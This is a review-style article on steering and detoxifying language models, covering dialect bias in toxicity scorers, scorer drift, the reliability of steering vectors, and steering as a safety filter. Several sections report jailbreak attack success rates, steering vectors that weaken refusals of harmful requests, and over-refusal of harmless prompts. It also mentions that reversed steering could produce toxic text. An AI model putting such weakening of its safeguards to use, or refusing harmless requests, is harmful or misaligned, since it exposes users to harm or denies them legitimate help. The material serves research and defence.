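Suppose a filter treats every mention of an actress as toxic and lets such a text through only once in 100 million attempts. The filtered model almost never writes about actresses, yet its perplexity on 100-token texts about them rises by at most 20%. This is because filtering divides the probability of a whole text by at most 100 million, and perplexity averages the resulting loss over all its tokens. The natural log of 100 million is about 18.4, so the loss per token rises by at most 18.4 / 100, or about 0.18, for a text of 100 tokens, and by at most 0.018 for 1,000 tokens.

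A large gap in loss between groups is therefore evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out. Studies of activation steering report small rises in Wikipedia perplexity, but these are weak reassurance for the same reason, especially since they average over all topics. A better test is to generate text and check how often each group appears and how the text portrays it.

### What stronger steering does to African-American English

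The bound applies to filters that accept or reject a whole text, not to methods that steer every token, which can do damage at each one. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured this damage on GPT-2 Medium. They tested PPLM, GeDi, further training on harmless comments, and a filter that picks the least toxic of ten continuations.

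"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured how well steered models predict existing harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The two sets also differ in topic, which could account for some of the gap. Topic has less effect on the comparison between African-American English and White-aligned English, because each tweet in the first dialect had a counterpart in the second with the same meaning.

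Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's control strength ω, the ratio climbed to almost 400. At that point, the model gave tokens in African-American English tweets, on geometric average, about 1/400 of the probability it gave tokens in the White-aligned versions.

Such a ratio exaggerates how much the method changes what the model writes. Perplexity becomes enormous when a method makes even a few of the tokens in a text nearly impossible, even if it leaves the rest alone. Krause and colleagues, who developed GeDi, used a strength of ω = 30 and found the text fluent at their own settings. But perplexity was nearly infinite at that strength, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 in their main comparison. A model can write fluently while avoiding words that a particular group of people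 would use, and this avoidance raises its perplexity on those people's tweets.

A human evaluation supports the main conclusion, though with smaller differences. Xu and colleagues gave each model the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-aligned English, and crowdworkers compared its continuations with plain GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were worse in topic, fluency and style after the African-American English prompts. The biggest drop was in staying on topic, where raters preferred GeDi only half as often for African-American English as for White-aligned English. With 50 prompts per dialect, the sizes of these differences are uncertain, but their direction was the same on every measure.

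Xu and colleagues write that someone who uses African-American English may have to switch to another variety to get a sensible answer, and that a system that avoids a group's name can't discuss the group at all. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, for example, would talk about Christianity but not Islam.

### Biased labels and biased samples

Two faults in the training data produce these errors, and they need different remedies. The first is in the labels, because crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for rudeness. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a 2019 experiment, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its likely dialect. In a later study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic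 and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective API's researchers likewise found that raters' identities had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity.

The other fault is in the choice of training comments, and correct labels would not fix it. People use the word "gay" in both abuse and ordinary conversation. If a training set contains mostly the abusive uses, the word itself becomes evidence of toxicity. In an invented example, 60 of 100 training comments containing the word are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments. If a scorer had only the word to go on, 0.6 would be the correct score for a new comment containing it, according to the training data.

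According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw audited the labels in Perspective API's training data for accuracy before release, but users still found that it flagged harmless comments containing identity terms as toxic. A second audit showed that most of the training comments with terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. The remedy is to add harmless comments that mention the same groups, since more careful rating can't correct that imbalance.

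Detoxification passes both faults on to the language model. PPLM and GeDi steer away from text their classifiers label toxic. Further training on comments labeled harmless leaves out harmless comments mislabeled as toxic, as did Welbl and colleagues' training filter. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from using biased data to detoxify, whatever the method, and that stronger steering makes it worse. Their conclusion is convincing because the results are consistent across such different methods.

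### Does the bias persist?

GPT-2 is obsolete, but scorers with similar faults are still in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a Detoxify model used to grade several of the steering methods in earlier sections. On average, toxic-bert rated African-American English as 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English and gave it "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. The second ratio could be large even if both scores were tiny.

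*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters that developers use to select training data by language, toxicity or quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove African-American English than White-aligned English. The dialect was already scarce, making up as little as 0.007% of documents in one widely used collection.

However, Deas and colleagues used an automatic classifier to identify the dialect, and native speakers found features of the dialect in only 23% to 31% of the C4 documents with the highest confidence scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of musicians. Removing such lists doesn't discriminate against a dialect, so some of the 13 filters may be less biased than they appear.

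Language models favor standard English even without detoxification. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-trained models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on real tweets. Given the first part of a tweet in African-American English, all six tended to favor a continuation in standard English over one in the same dialect. This tendency was strongest for constructions such as "ain't nobody".

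In this case, the researchers used steering as the remedy. They built a steering vector from 7,000 tweets and their standard English versions, and added it at the four layers that most influenced the choice of dialect. This improved the match between context and continuation about twice as much as the best alternative they tested (prompting, a change to decoding or light fine-tuning), and largely preserved fluency in standard English. However, Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African-American users preferred chatbots that answer in standard English, and other research has found that they want to choose when a model uses the dialect. A steering vector that users can turn on would suit both findings better than one that is always active.

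These three studies cover scorers, filters and unsteered models, but none repeats Xu and colleagues' experiment with a current steering method and an instruction-trained model. Widely used tools still contain the cause of the bias, but it is unknown how much of the bias recent steering methods pass on. Methods that build a vector from pairs with the same content, as DeStein does, might pass on less, because a group's name largely cancels out when it appears in both versions. This would be easy to test with the tweets Xu and colleagues used.

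In languages other than English, toxicity scorers both mistake harmless speech for abuse and miss actual abuse. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective API overestimates the toxicity of German, while Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 when the same insult in English scored 0.97. A steered model could therefore keep using the Hindi insult while its toxicity score stayed low.

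Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors happen because scorers judge the words in a message instead of what the message does. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of hateful and harmless sentences that use the same words, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur reclaimed by the people it targets. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the hateful sentences from the harmless ones. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells online safety software, so they have an interest in showing that existing systems fall short. However, the team used public test sets and open systems that others can check.

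They also warn against counting only false positives. A scorer that can't recognize toxic text in a language, and so flags nothing, produces no false positives and may look perfectly fair while leaving that language's speakers unprotected.

### The scorer that changed without notice

Perspective API's faults mattered more than those of an ordinary classifier because so many people used it. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports over 1,000 partners and almost two billion uses a day. Because the service was free, it also became the standard tool for research. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 for social science research and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques.

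Jigsaw retrained the scorer from time to time without always telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the consequences by rescoring old texts. The number of Gehman and colleagues' prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023, a drop of 46% (the paper reports 49%, which doesn't match its own counts). Of the 25,000 sentences in the original collection that had scored 0.75 or more, only 5,228 still did.

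Some of these changes may have been improvements, since Jigsaw was trying to reduce false positives. But if a steering method from 2023 scores half as toxic as one from 2020, part of the difference may come from a more lenient scorer. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs from UDDIA, a detoxification method, only months after it was published, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Scores didn't change equally for all methods, so UDDIA now looked more toxic relative to the others, and a model trained further on harmless text looked less toxic.

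Rescoring also changed the rankings in HELM, a public benchmark for language models. The share of outputs scored as toxic changed for 13 of 37 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models were so close that small changes in the scorer could reorder them.

Pozzobon and colleagues found that models look less toxic when researchers rescore only the continuations than when the same version of the scorer judges both the prompts and the continuations. This happens because about 10,000 prompts originally classed as toxic now count as harmless, and these draw milder continuations.

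Retraining of the scorer may also explain why Niu and colleagues measured less toxicity in unsteered GPT-2 Large than the older figure they listed for it, though the prompt samples also differed. Pozzobon and colleagues advise rescoring all outputs at the same time, reporting the date, and treating old scores as incomparable if the outputs are no longer available.

From January 2027, nobody will be able to follow this advice with Perspective API. Jigsaw is closing it because demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and won't directly help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. Later scorers can be compared against this archive, but it can't score the output of a new steering method. To compare that output with older results, researchers will have to run both through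 another scorer, which they can do only if the earlier teams published their generated texts or someone can generate them again.

### When one tool selects the data and grades the result

Hartmann and colleagues' most serious criticism is that Perspective API was used circularly. It filtered training data, supplied labels for other classifiers, and then graded the resulting models. If it wrongly removes harmless text about gay people from the training data, the model will avoid the subject, and Perspective API will give that model an excellent score.

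They include DExperts among their examples, which is a little unfair because Liu and colleagues trained the expert and anti-expert on human labels. TIDE is a clearer case because it steers directly with Perspective API's scores. Saglam and Kalogerias checked their results with Detoxify, but Detoxify's developers trained it on data that Jigsaw released, so the two scorers probably share some errors. Welbl and colleagues took the precaution of filtering with a separate classifier, but this has the same limit because both classifiers learned from online comments. Agreement between two scorers is stronger evidence when they come from different data and definitions of toxicity.

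The definition of toxicity is itself uncertain. Jigsaw's public version requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, raters could label a comment toxic on either ground alone. They also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, which suggests that toxic posts can keep readers as well as drive them away. Perspective API also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. That is enough for 20-token continuations, but an assistant's long answer could turn abusive after that point.

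### Are language models better judges?

General language models are the obvious replacement for toxicity scorers. A representative of Discourse, which makes forum software, told users that its customers already moderate with a language-model feature that does everything Perspective API does and adapts to each community. Language models appeal to steering researchers because they can read the prompt, the conversation and a written definition of toxicity before judging an answer. In principle, that lets them recognise a reclaimed slur or a quotation that condemns abuse.

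The evidence so far is mixed on whether more capable scorers do better. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe messages. The more capable systems were better at separating hateful from harmless uses of the same words in nine of the eleven languages, but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. This widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages, even though most speakers gained. They also cite a test in 28 languages in which language models had difficulty with harm that depends on context, such as subtle slights.

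Dialect also remains a problem. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the six models classified the sentiment of tweets and their standard English versions. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of the pairs received different labels. Some differences may come from the translations, which another language model produced, and the study tested sentiment rather than toxicity. Still, a model used to judge toxicity could repeat the older scorers' errors if its labels change when only the dialect does.

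Hartmann and colleagues compared the available replacements with what they think researchers need and found that no existing classifier had both a fixed, citable version and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify covers seven languages but, according to its documentation, scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone. OpenAI's free moderation service has fixed categories, but the underlying model can change without notice, as Perspective API's did. With open-weight guard models such as Llama Guard, users can keep a copy of the exact version and write their own definition of harm, but a small change to that definition could alter the results, as retraining did.

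Some researchers recommend using human labels where possible, either alone or alongside calibrated open-weight classifiers. They also say that anyone who uses a language model as a judge should publish its settings and instructions. Studies of steering also need, at a minimum, to report scoring errors separately for each dialect and group.

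## Whether steering is reliable enough to serve as a safety filter

A safety filter must miss very little harmful text and block very little harmless text. It must also work when users try to defeat it, on long answers, and in languages other than English, without disturbing the rest of the model's behaviour. Most tests of steering cover only the first of these requirements, and only on short English texts.

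### From a benchmark score to a failure rate

Liu and colleagues' toxicity probability of 0.128 for DExperts is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25. Someone running a filter needs a different number, the share of individual texts that are toxic. Suppose every prompt carries the same risk p of a toxic continuation and the 25 samples are independent. The chance that all 25 are harmless is then (1 − p)^25, so

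1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.128

(1 − p)^25 = 0.872

p = 1 − 0.872^(1/25) ≈ 0.0055

That is 0.55%, or about 5,500 toxic texts per million by the scorer's labels, which contain errors in both directions.

The true average risk is probably higher than 0.55%, because prompts differ in risk and the metric counts a prompt only once, however many of its continuations are toxic. Suppose 13.8% of prompts carry a 10% risk and the others carry none. Each risky prompt then has a 93% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts, so the overall score is still 0.128, but the average risk is 1.4%, or about 14,000 toxic texts per million. The lowest average risk that fits the score is 0.55%, because 1 − (1 − p)^25 is a concave function of p (its curve flattens as p rises), and the average of a concave function can't exceed its value at the average. The highest is 12.8%, which would mean that about one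 prompt in eight always leads to toxic text and the rest never do.

Unsteered GPT-2 gives some idea of the size of this gap. In Gehman and colleagues' test, its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48, which implies that at least 2.6% of its texts were toxic. Surana and colleagues measured the rate directly by sampling one continuation per prompt and got 4.2%, even though Perspective API had become more lenient in the meantime. If the same ratio held for DExperts, its failure rate would be about 0.9%. This is a rough guess, since steering may change how unevenly the risk is spread across prompts.

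Even if a test finds no failures in n independent texts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so a clean run of 1,000 texts is compatible with 3,000 failures per million. TIDE had no failures in about 30,000 continuations from GPT-2 Large. That would ordinarily support a limit of about 100 failures per million, but TIDE had optimised those texts against the scorer that graded them.

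These figures all cover continuations of about 20 tokens. If each 20 tokens carried an independent 0.55% risk, a 400-token answer would have about a 10% chance of containing something toxic. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a single answer, because text that starts politely tends to stay polite, but it may not be for hostile conversations. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* cites automated attacks in several languages, during which models became much more vulnerable as the conversation went on.

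### When a steering vector pushes the wrong way

An average improvement can hide many inputs on which steering backfires. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at inputs one by one. They built steering vectors for 40 sets of questions about traits such as sycophancy and willingness to accept correction, and applied them to two chat models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed the trait. For each question they computed

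m = logit(answer that shows the trait) − logit(other answer)

at seven control strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended on that question, and a negative slope means that it does the opposite.

The slopes varied widely within every set of questions, and in several sets almost half were negative. An average would hide this. For example, if six questions have a slope of 2 and four have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, even though steering backfires on 40% of the questions.

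Some of the variation was unrelated to the trait. A vector might work better when the intended answer was labelled "B" rather than "A", or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the examples used to build the vectors, so balancing the data is not enough to remove this bias.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama-2 7B Chat with 36 sets of questions. Steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets. They tried seven kinds of prompt for building the vectors, and none was clearly better than the others. The vectors were most reliable when the pairs of examples differed in a consistent direction and when examples with and without the trait separated clearly along the vector, both of which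 a developer can check before using a vector.

These figures shouldn't be applied directly to toxicity. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and chat models that are now outdated. Toxicity is also probably one of the easier attributes to steer, because linear classifiers separate toxic from harmless activations well. But detoxification studies usually report averages, so it is hard to tell how many prompts their methods make worse, though this would be easy to report alongside the average.

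Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, to test whether vectors built without such instructions still worked. They mostly did, though less well on average, and they worked best when the model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a drawback for a filter, which is needed most when a hostile prompt has moved the model away from its usual behaviour.

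### Steering compared with a plain instruction

The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model what to do. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to answer ordinary requests while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

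score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A fluent answer about the bridge therefore scores 0 if it ignores the request.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in existing text. The table shows averages over two layers of each model.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
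|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear classifier's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat every steering method, even though Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 strengths for each steering method and concept. The gap was larger on the bigger model. ReFT-r1 nearly matched prompting at one layer of the 2-billion-parameter model (0.633 against 0.698), but at its best layer in the bigger model it scored 0.630 against prompting's 1.075. Prompting seems to work better as models improve, but steering doesn't automatically improve with them.

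Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the result for sparse autoencoders. With a better procedure for choosing and labelling features, autoencoders scored close to LoRA, though that would still leave them well behind prompting.

AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept to answers of up to 128 tokens, so it provides only indirect evidence about removing toxicity. It also doesn't include users who argue with the instruction. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which steering withstood attacks that defeated safety prompts and fine-tuning. This resistance may be the best reason to prefer steering for a safety filter.

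The detection results are more encouraging, as the linear classifier's direction was nearly the best at recognising a concept, although it was nearly the worst at producing it. In a safety filter, such a direction may be more useful as a detector that triggers a refusal or a new attempt, or that turns steering on, as conditional methods do.

### Other languages

Developers build most steering vectors from English text, and these vectors transfer unevenly to other languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested sentiment steering in 11 languages on three model families. In languages with a moderate or small amount of training text, vectors built from word lists in several languages worked better than English ones. One cause of failure was that a steering strength normal for English can be far too large for a language whose activations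 occupy a smaller range, which makes the output collapse.

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested refusals of dangerous requests, which many models give in English but not in languages such as Yoruba or Igala. The method takes the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless English prompts, scales it to a direction v of length 1, and changes the activations h to

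h + max(0, α − h · v) · v

Here h · v is the position of the activations along the refusal direction. If it is below α, the formula raises it to α. Otherwise the formula changes nothing. With α = 10, activations at 4 move up by 6 and activations at 12 stay where they are.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B at the highest strength tested.

| Language | Harmful requests refused, unsteered | Harmful requests refused, steered | Harmless requests refused, steered |
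|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% |

In Igala, the steered model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. In Hausa and Swahili, it refused both at almost the same rate, so steering mostly made it refuse more requests of both kinds. In Arabic, steering made the model less safe.

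The real benefit is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A check of 128 outputs from several models found that many apparent refusals from the smaller ones were statements that the model wasn't sure of the language. Steering raised the refusal rate of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B by 96 to 100 percentage points in four African languages, and most of the refusals checked were genuine, but Faruna didn't measure how many harmless requests this model refused. The paper's Arabic results are also inconsistent. The text reports that steering failed on every model, but one table lists a gain of 21 points for Llama 3 8B. According to another table, that model already refused 90% of the requests, so it could have gained at most 10 points. It is believable that steering transfers unevenly, but the exact figures need to be replicated.

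*From One to Many* (2024) found that the expert models in DExperts had to be trained more slowly to keep the method stable across several languages, and that this made it slightly less effective at reducing toxicity. The multilingual survey adds that people often mix languages or write one language in another's script, and that both can weaken a model's safeguards. A filter that works in Hindi and in English could still fail on a message that combines them.

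### Side effects on other behaviour

A toxicity filter shouldn't make a model worse at writing code or admitting uncertainty. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues tested for such effects across 67 behaviours, ranging from concise answers to recognition of harmful intent. They used three models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they built a steering vector for every behaviour and kept the ones that worked, which were 47 to 52 per model. They then steered each model at five strengths that kept the text readable, and had a larger language model rate the output from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 generated texts per model.

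Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and on the two larger models the strongest tenth exceeded about 0.75 points. Random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the effects are real. But these figures measure the change from one end of the steering range to the other, so a developer who steers in one direction from zero would see only part of it.

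About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering made the model either more elaborate or more terse. Many of the side effects may therefore reflect one change in style. However, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

The effects often weren't mutual. On the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. This rules out the popular shortcut of assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict effects that differ by direction, and it explained at most 23% of the variation.

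Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast that needs no steered text. From ordinary outputs, they learn a matrix W that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the layer where steering acts. They also train a linear classifier with direction r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is

predicted effect = (W · v) · r

If the method gives a positive result, steering should strengthen the behaviour. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be strongest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. That can help a developer decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests because the method is still wrong about a quarter of the time.

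### Removing the part that weakens safety training

Steering can weaken a model's own ability to refuse harmful requests, which is the most worrying side effect for a filter. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, a March 2026 audit, found that vectors built for seemingly harmless purposes can do this.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, proposed a correction in August 2026. They call it CAST, though it is unrelated to the conditional steering method of the same name. It assumes that one part of a steering vector does the damage and another part does the intended work. If r̂ is a direction of length 1 that captures the damaging part, the corrected vector is

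v* = v − (r̂ · v) · r̂

For example, take v = (2, −1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The overlap r̂ · v is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the correction subtracts 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.76, −1.32). The new vector has no component along r̂ but points in nearly the same direction as v.

The hard part is finding r̂, the direction to subtract. Earlier work had identified a direction linked to refusals, but subtracting it didn't help much. Li and Kasneci instead search for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful prompts. They require that the corrected vector keep its intended effect and that the model not start refusing harmless requests.

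The tests used steering vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and accepting correction on three models. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, averaged over the three vectors and seven attack settings.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
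| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Some cases were much worse than the averages. On Llama, the worst combination of vector and attack raised the success rate to 51.2%, compared with at most 4.7% without steering. CAST reduced the 51.2% to 8.3%. It also worked against three kinds of attack that Li and Kasneci hadn't used in the search, which suggests that the direction it finds isn't specific to particular attacks.

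The corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their original effect on average, depending on the model. On a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, false refusals rose by at most about four points compared with the original vectors. Both limits were necessary. In a trial on Llama without either, false refusals rose by 50 points and the vectors lost their intended effect.

The direction of steering also mattered. On the Qwen models, the damage came almost entirely from steering toward the trait, and steering away from it usually made attacks less successful. On Llama, steering in either direction could weaken safety. A developer who subtracts a toxicity vector therefore can't assume that the model becomes safer in other ways. Li and Kasneci didn't test toxicity vectors, so the effect of subtracting one needs to be checked for each vector and model.

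### Guardrails for instruction-trained models

Some decoding methods are designed to make instruction-trained models refuse dangerous requests. This is closer to what a deployed filter has to do than continuing a forum post politely. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of steering. It first computes a vector from examples of safe answers and adds it to the model's activations. It then adjusts the token probabilities using a second copy of the model trained on harmful answers, much like an anti-expert. For each token, it takes the larger of the two models' probabilities and rescales these maxima to sum to 1. It then subtracts 0.99 times the result from the first model's probability.

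In an invented example with two possible opening words, the safer model assigns "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, while the harmful model assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. The higher of the two probabilities for each word is 0.6 for "Sorry" and 0.9 for "Sure", which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6 so that they sum to 1. Subtracting 0.99 times these values from the safer model's probabilities gives "Sorry" a score of 0.6 − 0.396 = 0.204 and "Sure" a score of 0.4 − 0.594 = −0.194. The refusal's lead therefore grows from 0.2 to 0.398.

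The models in the main test date from 2023. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4.

| Test | Llama-2 7B, before | Llama-2 7B, after | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 12.5% | 3.0% | 69.5% | 29.5% |
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 2.7% | 65.0% | 21.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 3.6% | 59.1% | 34.6% |
| NicheHazardQA | 31.6% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 27.0% |
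| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% |
| HarmEval | 21.6% | 1.1% | 35.1% | 29.1% |

SafeInfer works well on Llama-2, which had stronger safety training than Mistral. On Mistral, it still misses between a fifth and a half of harmful requests, which is too many for it to be the only safeguard. The HarmEval results are less independent than the others because Banerjee and colleagues took both the safe examples and the harmful training data from HarmEval.

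Against five published attack methods, Llama-2's share of unsafe responses fell from 29–68% to 0–7%. Banerjee and colleagues did not report this test for Mistral, where it would have been more informative.

The method blocks few additional harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a computer process), the over-refusal rate rose from 17.8% to 20.1% for Llama-2 and stayed at 5.2% for Mistral. SafeDecoding, an older method that boosts the probability of refusals, reached 80.3% on Llama-2. The paper confusingly says it counts full compliance as refusal, so comparisons between the rates are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

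*Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, separates detecting unsafe prompts from responding to them. For each incoming prompt, the method computes two gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make it answer "Sure" or "Sorry". It flags the prompt only if both gradients are similar enough to those from known unsafe prompts. For a flagged prompt, the system writes the first words of a refusal and lets the model continue. This guarantees a safe opening, but the model can still comply after apologising. The method resembles a prompt classifier more than attribute steering.

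Chiniya and colleagues averaged the results over three model families. ToxicChat contains real conversations between users and chatbots. GradSafe, an earlier detector, uses only the "Sure" gradient.

| Method | ToxicChat: attacks missed | ToxicChat: harmless prompts flagged | XSTest: attacks missed | XSTest: harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 33.6% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
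| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 27.3% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| SafeDecoding | 7.4% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 45.1% |

The abstract of the Gradient-Controlled Decoding paper reports a 52% reduction in false positives compared with GradSafe. That roughly matches the results on XSTest, but on ToxicChat false positives rose by more than half. On both datasets, the method with fewer false positives missed more attacks, so much of the difference between the two methods may come from their thresholds. Gradient-Controlled Decoding missed only 0.2% of attacks on AdvBench, but every prompt in that set is harmful, so a system that refused everything would have missed none.

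A false-positive rate of 2.5%, though low for a research test, is high for a popular service. About 7% of the prompts in this version of ToxicChat are attacks. If the share in ordinary use were 0.1%, a million prompts would include 1,000 attacks. The method would catch about 730 of them and flag about 25,000 harmless prompts, or roughly 35 for every attack it stops. At that ratio, refusing every flagged prompt would mostly block harmless ones. Steering the answer or sending the prompt to a slower, more accurate check would make these mistakes less harmful.

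### Steering as one layer among several

The multilingual survey treats steering as a complement to other safeguards because steering doesn't fix the causes of unsafe output, such as safety training that is mostly in English. To address those causes, the survey recommends filtering the training data and training models on human preferences. It also recommends steering to adjust the text during generation, and guard models such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard to check prompts and answers separately.

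Large companies have studied steering, but a published experiment doesn't show that they use steering in a product. Chiniya et al., who work at Amazon, do not report that any Amazon service uses Gradient-Controlled Decoding. Durmus et al. steered Claude 3 Sonnet as a research experiment.

Combining safeguards could bring failure rates down to a more useful level. A guard model that catches 90% of toxic texts would cut DExperts' 5,500 failures per million to 550, if it did as well on those texts as on any others. But steering leaves behind the toxic texts that its helper models failed to recognise, and a guard trained on similar comments would probably miss more than 10% of them.

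## Whether steering tools make misuse easier

Dathathri and colleagues wrote in a one-paragraph ethics statement in 2019 that "nearly the same mechanism" could create more toxic language, and that such possibilities are inherent to general-purpose technologies like machine learning. They believed that "on balance this work creates more value than risks", but did not estimate either.

Researchers call this problem dual use. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the intentional, harmful reuse of technology and scientific artefacts, and offers a checklist that conferences can add to their ethics reviews. Some researchers doubt that text generation needs special attention. In a survey reported in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), one respondent called the question ridiculous and asked about the negative effects of matches, a hammer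 or a kitchen sink.

The misuse risk that a steering tool adds depends on how much more harm someone can do with it than with the tools they already have. The hammer comparison is fair up to a point, since almost anything can be misused, but it leaves out this added risk.

### Two arguments that the added risk is small

*Quark* (2022), which describes a method for retraining a model to avoid unwanted text, calls the added risk minimal because malicious actors can already adapt language models. This is a better argument than Dathathri and colleagues' because it is based on a comparison with the alternatives. But it depends on the assumption that making misuse easier changes little if misuse is already possible.

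Saglam and Kalogerias say that someone could reverse TIDE's optimisation to produce highly toxic text, but that this would have little malicious value because the method targets pretrained completion models.

Their results support their claim for those models. Unsteered GPT-2 Large produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for nearly every challenging prompt. Anyone who wants an insult from such a model only has to write the beginning of one, so reversing TIDE would gain them almost nothing.

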